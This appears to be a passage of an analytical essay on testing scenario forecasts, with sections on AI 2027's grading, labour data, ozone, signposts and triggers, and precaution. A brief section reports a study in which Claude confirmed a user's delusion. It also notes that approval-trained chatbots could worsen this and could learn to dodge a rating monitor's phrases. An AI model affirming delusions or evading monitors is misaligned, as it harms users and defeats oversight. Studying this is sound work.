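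They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's equations may no longer apply once a collapse begins. But "between 2024 and 2030" is still a claim about specific years, and part of it has already failed. Berndt Warm, who supports the model, reran the recalibrated version and found that world industrial output should have slumped by 2025. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), he reports that it had not.

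Warm blames data distorted by the COVID-19 pandemic. He raised the initial stock of energy resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, which brought the model's industrial output closer to world motor vehicle production. He admits that he can't reliably distinguish among the three resource values he compared using vehicle production up to 2025, and that it may take until 2028 to do so.

The missing slump shows that the recalibrated run's timing was wrong, but not that the idea that depletion will eventually end growth is wrong. But if supporters raise the resource estimate every time a slump fails to arrive, no failure could count against the idea. They could avoid this by estimating the resources from geological evidence, rather than from the output figures they want to explain, and then keeping to the resulting date. Warm does compare his value with an estimate from fossil fuel production,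 but doubts whether the two measure the same thing.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is easier to check because it makes many dated claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, helped write it and announced it in April 2025 as a scenario of "what we think the future of AI will look like". In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to consider, even if each is unlikely.

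Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", as a blog post in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped to write AI 2027. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

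*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's first year with what actually happened. For each quantity, it estimates the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The table shows some of the claims it checks.

| Claim | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
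| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. They then used that figure to update their forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months would take about 32, so the transition would start in late 2027 and finish by mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to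 between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 percent figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. They averaged by category instead, because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than AI capabilities. Their reason is sensible, but an author who publishes the scoring rule with the scenario doesn't have to defend the choice afterwards.

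Another grade depends on an error in a graph originally published with the scenario. The graph showed the length of programming tasks that AI systems could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Actual progress was 66 percent as fast as the graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as a central trajectory from the scenario's underlying model. The 104 percent figure is a better test of the model, though the 66 percent figure is the fairer grade for a reader who relied on the graph.

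AI 2027's low grade for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research, comes mostly from a wrong estimate of the starting level. Suppose the AI 2027 team had thought that AI made research 20 percent faster in early 2025 and would make it 40 percent faster by the end of the year. If they later learned that the true figures were 5 and 20 percent, uplift would have grown during the year but only reached the level where they thought it had started. Their actual estimates changed in this way after a trial found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the team said that the score reflected a revised view of the level of uplift more than of its growth rate. They added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

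One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argued that there was too little good data on uplift to grade it, and the authors agreed that they needed better estimates. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the grading post objected that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended. Some qualitative predictions were also very safe. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies train AI systems was already true when they published it.

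The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential models of AI progress with what happens, and note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from. Like AI 2027, forecasters in a survey expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while AI 2027 came close on the revenue of the leading company.

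Even perfect grades for 2025 would be weak evidence for the scenario's central mechanism, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress explodes, because this happens mostly in 2027 in the story. A critic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. Much of what happened in 2025 was compatible with both views. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people can expect the same scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because one of them thinks the scores matter less.

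### When the condition comes true

Occasionally, the condition of an if-then claim comes true by chance. In its 2020 stress test, the Federal Reserve estimated how much large banks would lose in an imaginary shock to financial markets. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, a similar shock hit real markets. In the article *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*, two advocates for the banking industry treat the real shock as a test of the Federal Reserve's models. They conclude that the models are inaccurate and should be open to public scrutiny.

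Banks have an interest in this conclusion, since lower projected losses can mean lower capital requirements. Their advocates may still be right, but comparing projected losses with real ones isn't enough to show it. The real shock only resembled the hypothetical one, and banks may have held different investments by then. The stress test treats the shock as instantaneous, whereas real banks could trade as prices moved. The Federal Reserve's heavy intervention in March 2020 also supported the prices of many assets that banks held.

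*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) separates two reasons why a projection can differ from what happens. The world may have departed from the scenario, or the model may be wrong about the scenario's consequences. Suppose a model projects that banks will lose $100 billion if share prices fall by 35 percent. Prices fall by 30 percent, and the banks lose $50 billion. If the model gives $85 billion when rerun with a 30 percent fall, then $15 billion of the $50 billion gap comes from the smaller fall in prices. The other $35 billion is the model's error, unless something the model left out, such as a rescue by the central bank, explains it.

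The two errors can also cancel out. If the model had projected a $60 billion loss from a 20 percent fall in prices, and banks had lost $60 billion when prices fell by 30 percent, the projection would have looked accurate. Rerunning the model with a 30 percent fall might give a loss of $90 billion, which would show that the model was far too pessimistic.

The rerun for the 2020 stress test would need the actual price changes and each bank's trading positions in March 2020. The Federal Reserve collects detailed data on those positions but keeps them confidential, so it is much better placed than the banks' advocates to run a fair test. Even a fair rerun would test the model only for a shock like the one in March 2020. Howerton and Lessler show that two models can have equal errors under the conditions that occurred but very different errors under those in the original scenarios.

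Their remedy is to compare many places. Suppose modellers have projected how many people in each US state would need hospital care for influenza at high and low vaccination rates. Actual vaccination rates will differ between states, so researchers can use the states with high rates to estimate what would have happened elsewhere if more people had been vaccinated. They have to allow for other differences between the states, such as the age of their populations. For the clerk scenario, researchers could compare offices that automated to different degrees, at least for harms that appear within a single office.

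A rerun also has to use the original model, but modellers who already know the outcome may be tempted to improve it first. Howerton and Lessler suggest building a simple stand-in for the model before the outcome is known, which anyone can later use to estimate what the model would have projected under the real conditions.

### Warnings that people acted on

If people act on a warning, the scenario's condition may never come true. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and later phased them out almost entirely. The ozone layer's survival doesn't refute a claim about what would happen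 if CFC emissions kept growing.

Scientists could still test the mechanism. In 1985, British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Two years later, measurements from research aircraft showed that ozone in the depleted region was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was most abundant. The early models had failed to predict the ozone hole because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. The warning was therefore wrong about where and how quickly the worst damage would occur, and the damage was more severe than expected.

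Nobody can observe an atmosphere in which CFC emissions kept growing, so researchers have to simulate one. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues projected that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. That figure is an if-then claim, but it is based on chemistry that scientists have tested in the laboratory and in the atmosphere.

An author whose predicted harm fails to appear can always say that the warning prevented it. There is evidence for this in the ozone case. After governments restricted the gases, chlorine in the stratosphere stopped rising and then fell, and the ozone layer stopped thinning. Supporters of *The Limits to Growth* can't easily make the same defence, because Turner himself says the world did not adopt the fundamental changes the book recommended. If the world economy is still growing in 2100 without those changes, the book's main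 if-then claim will have been wrong.

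## What should be monitored, and what would count as a warning?

A ministry worried about clerical skill can't wait until 2040 to find out whether offices still have it, because by then the people who could teach the work may have retired. It needs signposts, which are observable quantities that would develop differently under different scenarios. Each signpost needs a trigger, a value set in advance at which the ministry reviews its plan or starts to act.

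### From assumptions to signposts

While helping the US Army to plan, James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a way of finding signposts, which are signs that an assumption behind a plan is failing. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes how planners start from an existing plan and identify its assumptions. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force planners to change the plan, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. Planners watch for signposts for the assumptions that are both. They also look for ways to keep those assumptions from failing, and prepare in case they fail anyway.

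The same questions work for a scenario. Whether small or large firms automate first hardly affects the clerk scenario. But the scenario fails if clerks who only supervise software keep their skills, or if contractors can always step in.

Some assumptions that a scenario depends on make poor signposts because other scenarios depend on them too. Firms will increasingly adopt the software in both the clerk scenario and the happier one in which offices adapt, so the ministry should look for quantities that differ between the two. The triggers in this table are invented.

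| Load-bearing assumption | What to measure | If offices are losing the skill | If offices are adapting | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who only supervise get out of practice | Share of a normal day's invoices that sampled offices can send on a day without software | Keeps falling | Dips, then levels off | Below 70 percent |
| Too few young people learn the work | Clerks under 30 who have done it by hand for a year | Falls towards zero | Settles at a lower level | Half the 2026 number |
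| Outside help runs out | Contractors' staff who can work without the software | Falls | Holds steady, because clients pay for the service | One for every 50 client offices |

The number of clerical jobs is not one of these indicators because it could fall in either scenario. The ministry should set the triggers before it sees the data, since people who dislike a result can usually find a reason to dismiss it.

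### How much should a sign change the odds?

Suppose the ministry gives the clerk scenario a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. When it observes a sign, it should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the sign is in each case:

new odds = old odds × P(sign, if the scenario is unfolding) / P(sign, if it isn't)

If poor results on the days without software are three times as likely under the harmful scenario as otherwise, the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. If rising software sales are only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12 percent. The ministry would need about six signs as weak as software sales to learn as much as it does from one poor test result. Those signs would also have to be independent, so six newspaper articles about the same sales figures would count as one sign.

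Good results should lower the ministry's estimate of the probability that offices are losing the skill. If they wouldn't, poor results would be no reason to raise it. Suppose the probability of poor results is 60 percent if offices are losing the skill and 20 percent if they aren't. The probabilities of good results are then 40 and 80 percent, so good results halve the odds that offices are losing the skill and reduce the probability from about 10 percent to about 5 percent.

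False alarms can be common even with a fairly good signpost when the harm is improbable to begin with. On the same figures, if 10 of 100 countries in the ministry's position are losing the skill, 6 of those 10 will get poor results, but so will 18 of the other 90. Three-quarters of the alarms (18 of 24) will therefore be false.

The ministry could wait for poor results two years in a row. If the years are independent, the probability of poor results in both falls to 36 percent when the harm is real and 4 percent when it is not, so two poor results raise the chance of the harm from 10 to 50 percent. But waiting delays the warning by a year, and the ministry misses 64 percent of real cases in those two years, compared with 40 percent for a single test.

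Adding signposts also adds false alarms. With 20 independent signposts, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 64 percent. Officials can tolerate this if an alarm starts a short review, but if it starts an expensive programme every time, they will soon ignore it. The action an alarm starts should depend on what that action costs and what it could prevent.

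### Leaving time to act

A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) built this into a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. They work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its objective, then show the actions planners could switch to at that point in a diagram like a metro map. The date when those conditions arrive depends on which scenario unfolds, but planners don't need to know it in advance.

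The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal flooding. The agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres this century but also considered a worst case in which peak water levels rise by 2.7 metres. The options include raising the river walls, modifying the Thames Barrier and building a new barrier downstream. The agency did not have to choose among the long-term options in 2012. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and building on the floodplain, and can bring decisions forward. In its 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

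With simplified, invented numbers, suppose the present defences can cope with a rise of 90 centimetres, and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when the rise reaches 60 centimetres. If the rate could reach 2 centimetres a year during construction, work must start at 30:

trigger = limit of the present defences − (fastest plausible rate × years needed to respond)

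The 70 percent trigger for the clerks comes from the same reasoning. Suppose an office can survive a software failure if it can still send 40 percent of its invoices, the share it can send without the software could fall by 6 points a year, and training new clerks takes five years. The ministry must then start training them by the time the share falls to 70 percent (40 + 5 × 6). The 40 percent is a guess, whereas engineers can measure the height at which water flows over a wall. The ministry should therefore test how offices cope with real software failures and revise the figure.

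A trigger also must not respond to noise. In the winter of 2013–14, the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any earlier winter. A trigger set at 50 closures in one winter would have fired, but 41 of the closures were mainly due to heavy rain swelling the river. The barrier closed far less often the following winter.

### How long a slow change stays hidden

Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues (1998) worked out how many years of monthly data researchers need to detect a trend in environmental records such as ozone measurements. Their approximate formula is

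*n* = [(3.3 × *σ* / |*ω*|) × √((1 + *φ*) / (1 − *φ*))]^(2/3)

Here *σ* is the typical size of the monthly noise (its standard deviation), and *ω* is the drift per year. The autocorrelation *φ* measures how strongly an unusual month tends to be followed by another like it. After *n* years, researchers have a 90 percent chance of detecting a real trend with 95 percent confidence.

Suppose the share of invoices that offices can send without software falls by 0.2 points a year, with noise of 1 point and an autocorrelation of 0.5. The first part of the formula is 3.3 × 1 / 0.2 = 16.5, and the square root is √3, or about 1.73. Their product is 28.6, and raising it to the power of two-thirds gives 9.3 years. The table varies one number at a time.

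| Case | Years to detect the trend | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| Drift 0.2, noise 1, autocorrelation 0.5 | 9.3 | 1.9 points |
| Noise of 0.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 points |
| No autocorrelation | 6.5 | 1.3 points |
| Drift of 0.4 a year | 5.9 | 2.4 points |
| Drift of 0.1 a year | 14.8 | 1.5 points |

A slower change takes longer to detect, but it has also done less damage by the time it is detected. A nine-year delay in detecting a fall of 1.9 points isn't alarming in itself, but it becomes dangerous if people meanwhile do something hard to reverse, such as closing the last college course in clerical work, or if the decline later speeds up. The formula assumes a steady drift, so it doesn't account for a decline that looks harmless for a decade and then accelerates.

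The ministry can shorten the wait by testing more offices, which averages out differences between them but not disturbances that affect all offices at once. It can also start measuring before it is worried, because the nine years begin with the first measurement. It doesn't need 95 percent confidence to start a cheap review.

People can also miss a slow change because they get used to it. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Loren McClenachan (2009) found an example in photographs of sport fishers posing with their catch at Key West, Florida. The average trophy fish weighed almost 20 kilograms in 1956 and 2.3 kilograms in 2007, yet customers paid about as much for a trip, after inflation.

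A monitoring system can miss a gradual decline if its baseline keeps moving. Suppose clerical skill falls by 1 percent a year, and an alarm sounds when skill is more than 5 percent below its level three years earlier. The alarm never sounds, although about a quarter of the skill is gone after 30 years. If the alarm compared skill with its level in a fixed starting year, it would sound in the sixth year.

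### Are AI tools shutting young workers out?

The best-developed signpost for AI's effect on junior workers uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025.

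Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and overall employment held up. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks these trends and presents such groups of workers as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer a different explanation, which is that remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. The jobs most exposed to AI are also mostly jobs that people can do from home. Ranking occupations by AI exposure and by how easily they can be done remotely gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

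Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The predicted fall was around 5 percentage points by 2025 for a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations). When they put both into the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

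The timing gives some support to this view. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis which found that remote work, but not AI, helped explain rising unemployment among young graduates.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can look at jobs that AI could partly take over but that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, even among jobs that can't be done remotely. Across all occupations, the gap in growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 percentage points, and adjusting for remote work reduced it only to about 15. They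 also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

Different data may explain much of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors by position and work history, whereas the payroll study defined them by age. Neither study's data cover the whole labour market.

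The strongest evidence for AI's role is that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with tasks. Remote work doesn't obviously explain this pattern.

But the payroll evidence has serious weaknesses. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. This adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, or it may remove the effect of the pandemic's harm to recent graduates' education. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which is compatible with no gap. If the survey is more accurate, a national warning based on ADP's clients would have been premature.

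The choice of baseline also matters. Young workers' relative employment in jobs exposed to AI rose unusually high early in the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak, but by about 17 points from its 2018–2019 level. The second figure is fairer because part of the fall from the peak only reversed a temporary boom.

Broader figures are even less useful for identifying the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more exposed to AI, and infers that AI is probably not the cause. This is a good argument against blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, but AI could still be widening the gap between occupations. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank thinks the evidence doesn't yet show that AI or remote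 work caused the pattern. Employers' plans also change quickly. The same paper reports that in the autumn employers expected to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by the spring they expected to hire 5.6 percent more.

The payroll gap is therefore weak evidence that AI is the cause, but a ministry worried about clerical skill can act before settling that question. Young people who don't get hired won't learn the work, whether the reason is AI or remote work, and Lambert and Schindler themselves warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring would reduce the supply of experienced workers. The cause does matter when the ministry chooses a remedy. Better supervision of remote staff could restore junior hiring if remote work is to blame, but it would do much less if firms no longer need juniors.

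More data should help identify the cause. If remote work is responsible, junior hiring should recover in firms that bring their junior staff back to the office. If AI is responsible, the gap should keep growing even in those firms as the tools improve.

A trigger based on this gap would have to specify the method of calculation. An earlier version of the payroll study emphasised an estimate of 13 percent for July 2025, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The simpler calculation now gives 15 percent for the same month, so a trigger of 14 percent would have been met only under the simpler method.

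### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

Employment figures don't measure whether people who still have jobs are letting AI replace their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for something close to this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A version of Claude rated whether each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

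The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that people were plotting against them. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

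These figures measure potential harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. Users appeared to adopt and act on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and to act against their own values in 0.018 percent. The real rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message Claude wrote may never go back and say so.

The trend matters more than the level for monitoring. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the researchers don't know whether they caused the rise. Different users may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

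A change in what people talk about could alone produce such a rise. Suppose 10 percent of conversations are about relationships, and 8 percent of those are worrying, compared with 1 percent of all other conversations. The overall rate is 1.7 percent. If relationships grow to 20 percent of conversations, the overall rate rises to 2.4 percent, even though the rate within each group stays the same. A useful signpost would therefore track each topic separately. It would also sample from all users, including those who leave no rating.

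The trigger would also need consistent ratings. Over 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but a rater who called every moderate case mild would also be within one level on those cases. If the trigger concerned moderate cases, this error could hide the whole problem. A newer rating model might also create a false trend by using different thresholds.

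The study doesn't count every loss of skill as disempowerment. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where she wants to go. By this definition, the rate of disempowerment could stay flat while clerks forgot how to write invoices. The argument for gradual disempowerment also depends on whether institutions still need people, which the study can't show because it concerns individual users.

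Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose signposts that come closer to this. They suggest that organisations track how many people belong to the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose a panel of five decides benefit claims by majority vote. With two AI members, every decision still needs at least one human vote, but with three, the AI members can outvote the people. A simple count of staff would not show that replacing the third person matters more than replacing the first two.

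Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could return decisions to people. The invented days without software test this on a small scale. For the benefits panel, the organisation would need people who still knew the rules and had the authority to apply them.

### RAND's triggers

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues recommends explicit triggers for reviewing plans. Its two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. If either happens, planners should reconsider scenarios in which very capable AI arrives late.

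Milestones such as AI finishing long projects or doing half of AI research are more concrete than "AI becomes transformative", but two officials could still disagree about whether either has happened. A system might finish one long project in ten, or nine in ten. Half of AI research could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the useful results. If AI wrote all the code while people chose all the experiments, each measure would give a different answer.

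The research trigger also depends on data that AI companies hold. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the evidence comes from researchers at these companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. They also acknowledge that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace of progress. If so, passing 50 percent would be about as likely under steady progress as under a take-off, so it should change the estimated odds of a take-off very little.

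Both triggers measure the wrong thing for gradual disruption, because even mediocre AI could erode clerical skill. Sarma and colleagues partly allow for this. They want security measures to respond to what AI can do, but say labour policy can respond to visible effects on jobs and wages.

The effects of gradual disruption may take years to detect, and retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare these programmes in advance. The Thames calculation leads to the same advice, because the trigger for action must leave enough time to prepare, and a government that waits for large job losses will start too late.

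Sarma and colleagues caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They conclude that indicators should guide continuing assessment without committing governments to specific responses.

This is a sound objection to automatic action, because nobody can foresee every circumstance in which a threshold will be crossed, but a weaker one to triggers that start a review. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed those exams, so their inaction doesn't show that such a promise would fail. Requiring a named official to publish an assessment within 60 days of a milestone leaves the response open but makes the milestone harder to ignore.

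### When the indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues apply this law to AI benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguished between them. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions during training.

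User approval is another unreliable target. *Who's in Charge?* reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its chatbot to win approval could make the problem worse while its satisfaction figures improved. If regulators instead set a target for the number of conversations a rating model flags, the company could train the chatbot to avoid the phrases the model recognises.

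The ministry's test of clerical skill has the same weakness. Offices that know the date can bring back a retired clerk for the morning, and they have good reason to if their funding depends on the result. The ministry could choose offices at random, give no notice and keep the results separate from funding. It could also compare the test results with how offices perform during real software failures, which come without warning.

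## How much precaution does a possibility justify?

Surprise tests in a few randomly chosen offices are cheap, so the ministry could defend them by saying that clerks might be losing their skill. It would need a much better argument for a law that stops software from writing more than half of an office's invoices. A sceptic may object that a mere possibility supports neither measure. Almost anything might happen, so if a mere possibility justified one precaution, it would justify every precaution.

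The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls an inference from what could happen to what people should do a "mere possibility argument". He thinks some of these arguments succeed, though he agrees that people can produce them without limit, since nearly any action could start a conflict that ends in war. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and, for fun, is about to fire it at his own head. He should put it down, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded. It would be much less reasonable to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ because they could prove toxic after years of use.

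The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, but stopping the research could deprive patients of a cure. How much precaution a possibility justifies therefore depends on what would be lost by taking the precaution and what else it might cause, and the sceptic's objection leaves out both.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on possible harms. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

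In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Letting software write the invoices might destroy a skill that offices will need, but limiting the software might delay payments to hospitals until some have to close wards. The strong version forbids both options because it forbids any step that might do serious harm.

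Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They care more about losses than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and ignore the side effects of regulation. A detailed scenario can narrow their attention further. Readers of a story about offices paralysed by a software failure may never think of the hospitals, because no story describes them.

One reply is that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that his argument assumes any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions concern only severe dangers. But the philosopher Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that requiring a minimum of harm or evidence doesn't remove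 the contradiction, because a precaution's side effects may meet the same requirement. A regulator also can't treat side effects as a separate matter. For example, doctors give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, but Steel thinks a policy on their use should also consider that overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version as a rule that shifts the burden of proving safety to firms, so that they must research the risks they create. This works best when one firm wants to sell one dangerous product. It suits gradual disruption less well, because each office's decision to buy the software may be harmless, and no single buyer or seller could show what happens if every office buys it.

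Critics of the weak version, by contrast, call it trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel replies that even a general ban on letting uncertainty paralyse decisions rules out relying only on cost-benefit analysis, if that means taking no precaution until someone has shown that its expected benefits exceed its costs. A finance ministry that required such proof could block every measure against a slow harm until it was too late to act on the evidence.

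### Gardiner's conditions for avoiding the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases the principle on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is often absurd as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first option, even if the outcome worth 5 has only a 1 percent chance. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to decisions that meet four conditions:

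- Decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she would hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear.

The ministry's case fits Gardiner's conditions less well. Monthly practice days without the software require little sacrifice, but they can't guarantee that offices will keep the skill. A strict limit on software comes closer to guaranteeing it, but people would care a great deal about what they gave up. Steel objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is easy, so other rules would usually recommend the same thing. The conditions offer little help when a precaution requires a large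 sacrifice or is only partly effective, which is true of most precautions against slow harms.

### Steel's proportionality test

Steel's solution is to require that a precaution be proportional to the threat. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions.

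To apply the test, the ministry has to state how serious a harm must be, how much evidence it requires and what it will do. Suppose its rule is: *If a practice could leave offices unable to work for weeks, by a mechanism that researchers have observed in at least one organisation, restrict it.* The invented study of hospital billing clerks would bring heavy software use under this rule. But suppose one region has already tried limiting the software, and its offices stopped work for weeks because they had too few clerks. The rule would then forbid the limit as well, so the limit fails the consistency test. Practice days pass the test because losing one day a month doesn't stop an office for weeks. If two forms of practice worked equally well, efficiency would be a reason to choose the cheaper one.

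The test answers Sunstein's objection because it doesn't forbid every option and it makes the ministry check the side effects of its own policy. But its results depend on how the ministry defines a serious harm. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Steel for calling the possible effects of climate change catastrophic but not those of a carbon tax that would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. Most people would agree with him about both, but the review objects that he gives no general way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The ministry could likewise make the limit pass by changing "weeks" to "months".

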